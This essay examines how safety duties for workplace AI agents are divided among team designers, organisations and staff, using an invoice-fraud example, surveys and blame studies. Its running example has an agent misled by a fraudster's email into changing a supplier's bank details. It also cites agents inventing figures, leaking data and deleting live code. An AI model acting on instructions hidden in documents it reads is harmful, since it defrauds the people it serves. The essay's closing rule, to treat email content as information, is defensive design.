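# Who is responsible for the safe use of AI agents at work: team designers, organisations and team members

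## AI agents in workplace teams and the people around them

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools such as databases or payment systems. Companies and public bodies have begun to place agents in teams with human staff, where the agents draft documents, sort requests, write software and sometimes spend money. Agents make mistakes, and these can alter a record or send a payment before anyone has checked the agent's work. Responsibility for preventing, noticing and answering for such mistakes could fall to the staff who work beside the agent, the people who configured it, the organisation around them, or the company that built the underlying technology.

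### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Nobody has settled on a definition of an agent, but a workable account comes from Singapore, where the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates media and telecoms and advises companies on AI. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent by its parts. Simpler applications, chatbots included, can have the first three:

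- the model, a language model that interprets what comes in and works out a response;
- the instructions, written in ordinary language, which set the agent's role and its limits;
- the memory, where the system keeps information from earlier exchanges or from outside sources.

Two more parts, planning and tools, let an agent take on longer jobs. Planning lets the model lay out a series of steps for a task and follow them. Tools connect it to other systems, so that it can write to a file, update a database or make a payment. One agent can also serve as a tool for another, so that a supervising agent hands parts of a job to specialised ones.

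Suppose a company wants help with its suppliers' invoices. An employee who pastes an invoice into a chatbot gets text back, perhaps a warning that the total looks wrong, and then takes any action needed. An agent built on the same model could open the invoice when it arrives, look up the purchase order, compare the two and instruct the bank to pay. The model may be no better at reading invoices when used this way, but its output now goes to a payment system instead of to a person.

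Many of the faults in AI agents are old ones, such as language models' tendency to sometimes make things up and the ordinary security holes of software. Access to tools gives these faults new forms. An agent may call the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong input, and later steps build on the result. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders far too much stock, or too little. It also lists medical appointments booked for the wrong date, leaked customer details and the deletion of a company's live code.

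### What an agent may do, and how much it decides

IMDA distinguishes two aspects of an agent's power. The first is its action-space, the range of actions it is permitted to take. This depends on the tools the agent can use and on its permissions for each. Those permissions determine whether it is confined to a sealed-off test environment or can reach the company's internal systems or the outside world, and whether it can only read data there or also change it. The second is autonomy, how far the agent can choose its own way to the goal. Autonomy depends on the instructions (a fixed procedure leaves the agent far less choice than "use your judgment") and on how closely people are involved.

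The two vary independently, as two versions of an agent for software engineers, adapted from IMDA's illustration, show. One can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step, so it could do serious damage if that person stopped paying attention. The other can freely search and read files while it diagnoses a fault, but it can't change them or reach any outside system, so even if it reasoned badly, the files would stay as they were. "Computer use" agents are at the far end of the range because they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, and can therefore do nearly anything a person could do at the same machine.

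For the human side of autonomy, IMDA gives four levels of involvement:

- "Agent proposes, human operates." A person reviews and approves every action. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent on its own IT support desk. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, and an engineer has to sign off before anything executes.
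- "Agent and human collaborate." The agent needs approval at significant steps, and a person can take over at any time. At Bank of Singapore, agents read a client's tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. Staff check the work once the agents have assessed the documents, and designated reviewers give the final approval.
- "Agent operates, human approves." The agent stops only at critical steps or when something fails. The invoice agent would belong here if it paid ordinary bills unaided and waited for consent above a set amount.
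- "Agent operates, human observes." Nobody approves anything while the agent works, though someone may audit it afterwards. Dayos handles password resets roughly this way: no engineer takes part, and a reviewer goes through a sample of cases every two weeks.

The real cases fit the levels only loosely. In a password reset at Dayos, the employee who asked for help still confirms the agent's proposal, so "observes" describes the IT staff but not the employee. The Dayos desk also appears twice in the list, because the company sets the agent's level of autonomy separately for each type of request. About 60% of tickets go through without an engineer, and another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

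### The team and the four roles

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent who depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. This mutual dependence separates a team from a person using a tool. For example, a clerk and an AI agent are a team if the clerk relies on the agent to match bills to orders and the agent can't pay a bill until the clerk approves it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email is using a tool.

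Researchers use the term "human-AI team" broadly. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams and sorted them into five types. One experiment paired a person with a facial recognition system to control entry to a building, while another put two people and an AI on an aerial reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli question whether findings from one type of team carry over to another, and that doubt applies to much of the evidence on how people supervise AI.

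Some researchers would stop calling AI agents tools. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describe them as active collaborators that take on roles much as human colleagues do, but say that an AI, unlike a human teammate, cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions or actions. This seems right whether or not one thinks of agents as teammates. A manager can switch an agent off or reconfigure it, but can't call it to a hearing and ask it to bear the consequences. Any responsibility that a human in the same role would have carried therefore has to go to someone else.

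The terms for most of the people who could be responsible come from *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), which has 24 guidelines for the agent and three human parties around it. The team member (the paper's "interacting human") works with the agent day to day, giving it tasks, checking its output or acting on that output.

The team designer configures the team by setting the agent's role, goals, access and checkpoints. Yurrita and colleagues compare this role to that of a human team's manager, and note that in real organisations several people may share it, such as a project manager and a development team. At the Singapore office of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, for example, no single person holds the role. According to IMDA, the office uses three linked agents to draft parts of internal reports. An in-house unit writes the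 prompts and configures the tools, a technology risk team advises on access rights, and a "use case owner" ensures suitable human oversight.

The embedding organisation is the company or public body the team works in, acting through its higher management. It decides whether to use agents at all, and it controls matters outside any single team's control, such as staffing, training and audits.

The developer, the company that trains the underlying model or sells the agent, stands outside these workplace roles. Yurrita and colleagues leave model development out of their scope because organisations can adapt a model and build around it but aren't responsible for developing it. This division is less clear in contracts than in theory. IMDA lists several kinds of supplier between the model and the workplace, including platform and tool providers, and a company that builds an agent for its own staff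 is both supplier and user.

All four roles can contribute to a single error. Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details. The invoice agent updates the supplier's record and prepares a £40,000 payment, which the clerk approves without opening the invoice. The clerk, as the team member, failed to check the payment. But the designer had allowed the agent to change bank details as well as prepare payments, and the approval request didn't mention that the account was new. The organisation had given the clerk two hundred approvals a day and no training in what to look for. The developer had sold an agent that too readily changed records on the strength of a stranger's email. A change at any one of these four points might have prevented the loss, so identifying who caused it doesn't settle who should have had the duty to prevent it.

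### How many organisations use agents

There are good figures on the use of AI in general but few on agents, partly because statistical offices mostly don't count agents separately. The closest official figure comes from France's central bank. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a survey of some 7,000 firms between February and April 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A quarter of those used tools in a category that includes coding tools and AI agents. That is about one in six firms of this size, but the share using agents is probably smaller because the category also covers other tools.

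*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. The survey asked about AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing. Chatbots remain much more common, with 47% of respondents scaling them across the organisation, compared with about 20% for agents.

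These are answers from individuals, many of them senior, and such surveys tend to give high estimates. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, points to a survey of executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using some form of AI. Its own business survey in June 2026 put the figure at 35% of firms with ten or more staff, and only 10% of those firms described their use as extensive. In the United States, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Their data came from a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses, though only around one business in ten replied. Large firms use AI more, so the 18% figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by workforce. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks and didn't replace any or create new ones.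 Neither the British nor the American figures measure the use of agents separately.

In the British ONS data, 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. The two measures don't match exactly, but the ONS suggests that some employees use AI tools on their own initiative. An employee who sets up an agent that way is both team designer and team member, and the organisation may not know that the team exists.

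### Three ways to divide the duties

There are three views on how to divide safety duties among the people who configure these teams, the organisation, and the staff who work beside the agents. The first is that a named person should answer for each agent, whether or not that person caused the problem. The second is that duties should depend on control over the design, so whoever sets the agent's access and checkpoints has most of the responsibility. The third is that the organisation owes everyone involved a safe system of work, including enough time, training and supervision to do their part properly.

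Many authors combine these views. IMDA, for example, wants organisations to tie each agent to an accountable person or department, build limits into the design, and train staff. The views still favour different measures when money or attention is short. After the £40,000 payment, the company could appoint an owner for the agent, remove its permission to change bank details, or cut the clerk's two hundred approvals a day to a number a person can actually read.

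## The view that a named person should answer for each agent

After the £40,000 payment, somebody has to explain to the auditors what went wrong. The invoice agent is little help, because although it could generate an account of its steps, it would lose nothing if the account were false. Trent argues in *Don't Blame the Bot* (2026) that an agent can't bear the consequences of a mistake. Burke (2026), in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, quotes an earlier version of this idea, a rule from a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

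Some companies have dropped that rule. According to BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025), 10% of organisations in a global study said they had handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected 35% to have done so within three years. The named-owner view allows an agent to make decisions, provided that a particular person answers for what it does.

The argument for naming one person is that accountability helps both before and after something goes wrong. Afterwards, customers, auditors and courts have someone who must explain the loss and make sure it doesn't happen again. Beforehand, a person who expects to be questioned has a reason to check the agent's work. If five people could check it but none of them has to, each can reasonably assume that one of the others has.

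*AI Governance & Accountability*, by the software company Zartis, describes "orphaned" agents, which keep running with nobody in charge of them. Nobody renews their credentials or reviews their permissions. Nobody adjusts them when a connected system changes, such as when a database gains a new field, and their decisions can be subtly wrong for weeks before anyone notices. Zartis gives no figures on how common this is, but the account is plausible. It recommends keeping a register of every agent, with the owner's name, the data the agent can reach, what the organisation first authorised it to do, and the date of the last review.

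It is much less clear who the owner should be. The World Economic Forum (2026) wants a named executive to own the consequence whenever an agent acts. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders* traces each action back to the person who authorised it and makes that person accountable. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* advises giving each agent a named owner who answers for its behaviour as well as its benefits. Under the Forum's version, the finance director would probably answer for the £40,000. Under Bain's, it could be the clerk who approved the payment or the manager who let the agent prepare payments. These people have very different amounts of power, and most of the disagreement over the view is about which of them the company names.

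### What the expert panel agreed on

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG, a consultancy, asked a panel of AI experts from several countries whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of the 29 who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

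Much of the majority's reasoning was about the word "autonomous". Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy, and warned that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms and governments disguise their own responsibility. Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, said that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from their decisions.

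The language Chesterman objects to is common in business. In an earlier survey by the same two organisations, which Informa Connect quotes, 69% of executives said that companies need new ways of managing to hold agentic AI "accountable for its decisions and actions". The question's wording implied that an agent can be held accountable.

Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the panel's statement, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, took a middle position. She said organisations shouldn't treat agents this way for high-stakes decisions, but elsewhere "it may be just fine".

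The dissenters have a point, because the panel's statement can mean two things. A company might treat an agent as a decision maker in practice, expecting it to act unaided and designing limits and audits to suit, or it might treat the agent as the party that answers for the outcome. Dayos does the first with its password resets, which doesn't require the second. Someone could reject the statement in the first sense and still think that a human must always answer. The vote is therefore good evidence that experts dislike handing responsibility to machines, but weaker evidence for naming one owner, which the panel didn't vote on.

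Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe, who wrote up the results, proposed that step. They recommend naming an accountable human for every decision, since courts, regulators and boards will want one. Their next recommendation is to "govern the system, not the agent", with responsibility shared among the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who scoped its use. According to SmarterArticles, these two recommendations are in tension. A company can write a name on a form in a minute, but sharing responsibility among several firms and departments takes considerable work, so the company may do only the first.

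### What the view asks of team members

An owner can't read everything that an agent produces, so the view also places duties on the staff who handle its output each day. For the clerk who works with the invoice agent, they would be roughly these:

- Understand the agent's limits. The clerk should know that the agent can change bank details and that a stranger's email can mislead it.
- Check the work before passing it on. The clerk should open the invoice before approving the payment, much as a lawyer has a professional duty to check a filing.
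- Disclose the agent's part. A colleague who receives the month's figures should know which ones the agent matched and which ones a person has looked at.
- Escalate doubts. If a long-standing supplier suddenly has a new account, the clerk should hold the payment and ask someone. Enterprise AI World would have companies treat this sort of scepticism as part of the job.

Staff have begun to expect some of this from one another. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and then surveyed 1,534. In the survey, 732 people rated 75 qualities for a human co-worker, and 802 rated the same qualities, identically worded, for an AI. Respondents disagreed over whether an AI should own outcomes at all. In both the interviews and the survey, employees also raised obligations that people have when they prepare,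 share and take responsibility for work done with AI. Microsoft sells AI tools and its staff use them routinely, so these expectations may be more developed there than in most offices.

The person who receives the work has a particular stake in whether it has been checked. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey of American desk workers in which 38% said they had received "workslop", AI-generated material that looks finished but isn't. Those recipients estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. An employee who skips the check saves a few minutes but leaves the checking to a colleague, who may not know that it still needs doing.

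Disclosure ought to be the easiest of the four duties, but people who disclose can lose standing. Other studies that Choudhuri and colleagues review found that people trust someone less after they admit to using AI, and judge users of AI to be less competent. In another, workers assumed that clients could spot the use of AI and so mentioned it only passively, even though the clients wanted to know. If a company simply tells staff to be open about AI, those who comply therefore lose a little standing that less scrupulous colleagues keep. The company could prevent most of this loss by making disclosure automatic, for example with a standard line on every document that an agent has helped to draft.

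Choudhuri and colleagues note that an automatic log of what a system did can't reliably recover a human judgment that nobody put into words. The log for the £40,000 payment would show that the clerk clicked "approve" at a certain time, but not whether the clerk had compared the account numbers, or had seen that the account was new and found a reason to accept it. An owner who wants to know how well the checks work needs the reviewer to record what they examined, at least for the larger payments.

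### How blame reaches the nearest person

The main objection to named ownership is that the named person will tend to have had little say over what happened. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave this problem its usual name, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the firms behind it. One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to fly by hand with unreliable readings after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

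The clerk is in a similar position. The clerk's approval is the last human act before the money leaves, and it has a name and time attached. The designer decided to let the agent edit bank details months earlier, perhaps in a meeting without minutes. An investigator working backwards from the loss will find the clerk first. As SmarterArticles argues, Shah's complaint about laundering blame can apply here too. A company that stops blaming "the AI" may instead blame the nearest employee, who signed off on a system they didn't design and had little power to stop.

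Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, finds that nearly every policy framework treats the agent as the source of risk, to be watched and constrained, and the human overseer as a backstop who can safely be trusted. Hardoon would hold both to the same standards. This matters for named ownership because that approach depends on the owner noticing problems, and listing someone on a register doesn't show that they do.

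Long workflows make it harder to say who should answer. SmarterArticles describes a conceptual framework, published in 2026 in the journal *Digital Society*, that uses "responsibility cascade" to mean the gradual loss of moral responsibility over the steps of an agentic workflow. Splitting the invoice agent into three shows how this could happen. The first agent reads the fraudster's email and updates the supplier's record. The second compares the invoice with the updated record and finds that they match. The third prepares the payment, and the clerk approves it. Each step after the first is correct given what came before. Whoever configured the matching agent can say that it matched correctly, and whoever configured the first agent can say that two more steps and a human check were still to come. Everyone therefore has a partial excuse, and no single decision looks like the cause.

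The complaints about the cascade, where nobody is responsible, and the crumple zone, where the wrong person is, are compatible. If responsibility is spread thinly along the chain, the person at the end is the easiest to blame. A supporter of named ownership could answer the cascade complaint by appointing one owner for the whole chain instead of one for each agent. That seems logically right to me, but it would help only if the owner could see and change all three steps.

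### Experiments on who gets the blame

Elish argued from cases, while Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested a related idea in four experiments with 1,801 people from an online panel. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications in a two-member team with either an AI system or a human colleague. They then learned that the team had made a harmful error, but not which member had caused it, and divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score put more of it on the employee. In some versions participants imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

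| Experiment | Who participants judged | The team's error | Score beside an AI | Score beside a colleague | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Another employee | Falsified client finances | about 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 (602 people) | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
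| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 (601 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In every comparison, the employee was held more responsible when working with an AI than with a colleague, by 7 to 14 points. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. Wrong file numbers, which only meant some overtime for another team, led to about as much blame as falsified finances.

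Despite these shifts, people still divided responsibility between the human and the AI. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI rated their own responsibility slightly below the midpoint. In the fourth, observers gave an employee working beside an AI 64 points, while people imagining themselves in that position gave themselves 56. An employee who thinks responsibility was shared about equally may therefore find that others hold them more responsible.

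Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People see the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question or overrule it, so they hold the human to account. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of difference. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made. The researchers also tested whether the effect arose because AI threatens people's sense of worth or because people see less of a mind in it, and neither explanation accounted for it.

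If the explanation is right, the effect could shrink or even reverse for agents with a lot of freedom, and Nyilasy and colleagues propose testing that. Labels may also matter. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes research in which managers shifted accountability to an "AI employee". The loan experiments also have common weaknesses. They used imagined scenarios from a single industry, the researchers didn't preregister them, and participants gave their judgments on a slider, which is very different from deciding a real disciplinary case.

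The results suggest that people accept responsibility alongside an AI fairly readily, which the named-owner view requires. Nyilasy and colleagues count this as a possible benefit, but they also warn of unfair blame and distorted learning from failures. The distorted learning may be worse for safety. If the company decides that the £40,000 went missing because the clerk was careless, it will retrain or replace the clerk, and the agent will still be able to change bank details.

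### Workers who answer for decisions they didn't make

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked in American healthcare (six people), finance (five) or management (five). Everyone had been using an AI system at work for three months or more. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. They asked who made the important decision, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. From the answers, they identified three roles that an AI can have.

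When the AI acts as an assistant, it supports a worker who makes the decision and answers for it, so authority and accountability stay with the same person. The healthcare systems worked this way, suggesting diagnoses or flagging possible problems on a scan. The workers' complaints were about information. One radiologist wanted the system to warn when its performance might suffer, for instance because of the thickness or angle of the image slices. Workers have a duty to understand the agent's limits, and this radiologist was willing to allow for the system's weaknesses but couldn't do so without knowing when they applied.

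When the AI acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and the worker explains it. The five finance workers used automated underwriting systems, which approved or refused loans. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer", one banker said, adding that customers asked the banker why they had been refused. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could only apologise. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed this context, and they had few ways to add it or change the result.

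An AI acts as a manager when it directs the work or when everyone is expected to follow its recommendation. Two crew members at a multinational chain worked to an automated schedule, and a person visited to check that staff were following it. A director in recruitment could depart from the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so to the team, and said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

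Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the problem common to these roles, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide them has moved to the AI. The problem was clearest in the arbiter role. Sixteen interviews can't show how common it is, and each role came from a single sector, so it is hard to separate the effect of the role from that of working in a hospital or a bank. The study's definition of AI also included rule-based software, and many of the systems studied had less freedom than the invoice agent. The interviews do establish that people already hold jobs with this problem, and that such jobs can exist without more capable agents.

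A larger field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology suggests the same. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described it in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they found that employers expected workers to justify and defend AI decisions that the workers hadn't made. When workers couldn't keep learning from the people they explained those decisions to, having to explain them tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. Defending an agent's decisions all day may therefore make someone less critical of it, which is a difficulty for the named-owner view because it relies on accountability to make people more critical.

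### When ownership is fair

Supporters of named ownership can accept most of this and reply that it shows companies are naming the wrong people. They can argue that ownership is fair when the owner has the time to examine the agent's work, the information to judge it and the power to stop it. Both research teams give advice consistent with this view. Nyilasy and colleagues want organisations to spell out who can override the AI, how staff escalate a problem and which of its outputs are only advice. Lee and colleagues want organisations to ask, before deployment, where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable and what the worker will need as a result.

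The clerk met only one of the three conditions, the power to refuse. With two hundred approvals to handle in a seven-hour day, the clerk had about two minutes for each, if they did nothing else. The approval request didn't mention that the account was new. On paper, though, the power to refuse was enough to make the payment the clerk's decision.

A harder case is a loan officer whose customer went bankrupt after a medical emergency. The underwriting system has refused the loan. The officer thinks the refusal is wrong, but can't see which factors produced it, add the missing context or change the result. By the reply's own standard, this officer can't be the owner of the decision, even if the bank's register lists them as the owner. The officer still has a duty to tell the customer that a system made the decision, to avoid inventing reasons for it, and to report that it looks wrong, though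 reporting helps only if the report reaches someone who can act on it.

The bank could fix this in two ways. It could let the officer record the exception and override the system, so that the officer has a decision to answer for. Lee and colleagues recommend some form of this for arbiter systems, along with explanations that tell customers what would have to change for a different result. The bank could instead name the head of lending, who can change the system's rules, and give officers a quick way to send cases up. But the head of lending wouldn't know about the medical emergency until the officer's message arrived, and couldn't study every refusal. The World Economic Forum's named executive would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. In a big organisation, there may be nobody who has the time, information and power to answer for an agent alone, in which case the agent needs more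 than one named person. The head of lending could answer for how the system works in general, and the officer for the cases that the officer can correct.

An owner with real power to overrule an agent may still not use it. The recruitment director had that power but usually went along with the system, because disagreeing required an explanation and agreeing didn't. Overruling the agent has to be no harder or riskier for the owner than accepting its answer, and the owner can't arrange that alone. Whoever configures the lending system decides whether the officer's screen has an override and what it shows about the refusal. The bank decides how many customers the officer sees in a day and what happens to officers who often overrule the system.

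## The view that duties should follow control over the team's design

Supporters of the second view of responsibility would give each duty to the person best able to carry it out, which for most safety duties means the team designer. Whoever sets an agent's role, goals and access determines which errors are possible, and often whether anyone could notice them in time. For example, a loan officer can't be at fault for failing to use an override if the person who designed the screen didn't include one.

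The £40,000 payment shows the practical case for matching duties to control over the design. The clerk could have prevented the loss by opening the invoice, but checking reliably would mean opening all two hundred invoices every day. The designer could have prevented it by not giving the agent permission to edit bank details. That decision takes a few minutes, and it would have worked no matter how tired the clerk was or how convincing the email was.

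An agent also doesn't respond to much of what a manager would try on a person. Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Quality Model for Hybrid Intelligence Teams*, asked researchers which properties of good human teams also suit teams that include AI. Fifty people joined the opening session and 15 completed the questionnaires. Coaching, rewards and recognition carried over poorly, because people and AI are too different. A manager can praise or warn a clerk, but to make an agent more careful the manager has to change its instructions, its permissions or the checks around it, which are all design decisions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, a proposal for a research workshop. They acknowledge that agents lack social accountability and make unfamiliar kinds of error, such as inventing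 citations, and treat both as problems for designers to solve.

Control requires the power to change a setting and the knowledge to choose it well, and one person may not have both. An IT administrator may be able to change an agent's permissions without knowing how invoice fraud works, while a clerk who knows the common methods of fraud may have no access to the permissions.

### How Yurrita and colleagues wrote their guidelines

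The 24 guidelines by Yurrita and colleagues are the most detailed attempt to divide duties by control. The researchers began with a workshop for 15 experts on human-AI teaming, of whom eight specialised in AI and seven mostly in how people work with it. The experts watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on the web, and imagined working for a company that wanted to build a similar agent that was better at teamwork. In three groups, they turned older design guidelines into requirements for engineers, then compared these with Dell'Anna and colleagues' list of team qualities.

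The comparison showed that the older guidelines were mostly about what the AI should do, with little on how the people around it should adapt. The experts therefore wanted the new guidelines to cover the human members and their work setting. They also wanted guidelines for each member instead of for the team as a whole, because people and agents need such different things. These two requests led to the division by role.

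Workshop participants also thought that an agent like Operator should ask for consent, avoid unsafe websites, and never make payments or modify files. By that standard, the invoice agent was misconfigured because it could change a supplier's record.

Next, Yurrita and colleagues searched a large database of computing research, found 241 papers and kept 93, which reported empirical studies of people and a language model communicating in ordinary language. Studies of agents in teams were scarce (Operator only came out in January 2025), so much of this evidence is about language models in general. The researchers collected 481 design recommendations, many of them overlapping. Some were explicit in the papers, and the researchers derived others from the results. They combined these with the ideas from the workshop to write 27 draft guidelines.

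The researchers decided who should follow each guideline by considering which party was "better suited" to carrying it out. This applies the control view to each guideline separately. The allocations were their own judgment, and they didn't test whether different ones would work better.

Ten more experts then tried out the draft. Each read about a problem between a person and an AI assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel, then went through the guidelines and suggested actions that could have prevented it. Five did this in a written survey and five by talking aloud, each for about an hour. The researchers dropped one survey because its answers got noticeably worse partway through, possibly from fatigue. They also merged three pairs of guidelines that seemed to overlap, which left 24.

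### The five stages and the four roles

The guidelines follow a team through five stages, which Yurrita and colleagues adapted from research on human teams. For the invoice team, the stages would look something like this:

- Early stages. The team gets its structure, and its members learn what to expect of one another. Someone decides that the agent will match invoices and the clerk will approve payments, and the clerk finds out where the agent's matching is weak.
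- Active collaboration. The team plans its work and evaluates the results, which the paper calls transition processes, and it coordinates and monitors tasks, which it calls action processes. Each feeds the other. If the clerk finds that the agent misreads one supplier's invoices, the two of them handle that supplier differently the next day.
- Completion. The team finishes a round of work, such as the month's payments, and documents what it learned.
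- Continuous learning. Throughout the other stages, the clerk and the agent learn from feedback, and the team adjusts when the system changes.
- Affect management. This also continues throughout, and covers people's feelings, relations within the team and the agent's apparent personality. It has some bearing on safety, since a clerk may check less if the agent's manner makes it seem more competent than it is.

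Eight of the guidelines show how Yurrita and colleagues divided the work among the three human roles and the agent:

| Who should act | Guideline | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Team designer | Choose how people and the agent communicate, based on the team's needs | 2 |
| Team designer | Make agents modular, so that the team's structure can change | 3 |
| Team designer | Customise the agent's behaviour for the task | 8 |
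| Organisation | Provide AI training and educational resources | 7 |
| Organisation | Audit the teams periodically | 21 |
| Team member | Use prompts that help to verify the agent's output | 11 |
| AI agent | Communicate plainly, with a focus on action | 12 |
| Team member and AI agent | Learn from past interactions and feedback | 20 |

Guidelines can assign duties to an agent even though it can't answer for them. Yurrita and colleagues explain that a guideline can enter the model through training or be written into the agent's instructions. A guideline for the agent is therefore work for whoever trains or instructs it. If the invoice agent buries a warning in the fourth paragraph of its message, the designer should rewrite the instructions.

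Some duties also depend on other duties being met first. Yurrita and colleagues expect team members to be able to check an agent's work with prompts if the organisation has trained them to write good ones. Under the control view, a company that skipped the training would have little reason to blame a clerk for writing poor prompts.

### Why customising the agent became the designer's job

In the draft, guideline 8 was for the team member. Experts in the talk-aloud sessions thought customising an agent might be too demanding for lay people, even after training in AI, and the researchers reassigned the guideline to the designer.

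The clerk's job shows why this is reasonable. Someone has to decide how closely an invoice must match the order, what the agent should do about a partial delivery, and which kinds of email should make it stop. The clerk could write these instructions in plain English, but has no easy way to know whether "be careful with new accounts" will lead the agent to hold a payment or just add a note to it. The designer can find out by running the instruction on fifty old invoices.

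Moving the job to the designer has a drawback, because the clerk knows things that the designer doesn't. If one supplier always bills in two equal halves, an agent configured without the clerk's help may reject the second half as a duplicate. The clerk should therefore tell the designer about such cases, and the designer should ask. The evidence for the move is also thin. It consists of the opinions of a few experts, and nobody compared agents customised by team members with agents customised by designers.

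In a smaller change from the same sessions, Yurrita and colleagues reworded an early guideline that recommended explanations to help people verify output. They replaced "explanations" with "information" because some experts worried that step-by-step explanations would make people rely on the agent too much. On the clerk's approval screen, that could mean showing the old and new account numbers side by side instead of a fluent paragraph on why the payment is fine.

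### What the evaluation measured

In the coding and legal scenarios, the experts who talked aloud considered all the guidelines relevant, with only minor doubts. The guidelines' relevance was less clear in the travel scenario, where one participant asked, "Who is the team here?", unsure whether it meant the customer or a customer service team. The guidelines therefore seem to fit workplace tools, such as the invoice agent, better than consumer products.

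These results can't support much more than that. The nine remaining participants were spread over four scenarios and rated the guidelines in nine groups, so no single guideline has its own score. All 25 experts in the project worked at academic institutions, and the literature review left out industry publications. One participant thought a database of failures would be useful, but added that "people tend to write really bad documentation." Practitioners might have had more objections of this sort.

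The larger limit is that participants rated the guidelines' relevance and clarity, but nobody compared errors in teams set up with and without them. According to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAMAS2026 best paper award winners* (2026), the paper won the top prize at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The prize suggests that researchers think well of the work, but it isn't evidence that the guidelines prevent harm. Yurrita and colleagues call the guidelines a starting point that organisations need to evaluate and adapt.

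### Configuring the invoice agent

The phrase "customise the agent's behaviour" leaves a lot for the designer to decide. Suppose the company has one person rebuild the invoice agent after the fraud, and that person understands both the finance software and how the clerk works.

The designer first rewrites the agent's written goal. Under the old goal, "pay suppliers on time", any invoice the agent held back counted as a failure. The new goal is to match each invoice to an order and a delivery, and to prepare the payment by its due date. The designer also adds two rules that the agent must follow even if a payment will be late. It must never prepare a payment to an account that isn't on the supplier's approved record, and it must treat anything written in an email or an invoice as information to check, not as an instruction from the company.

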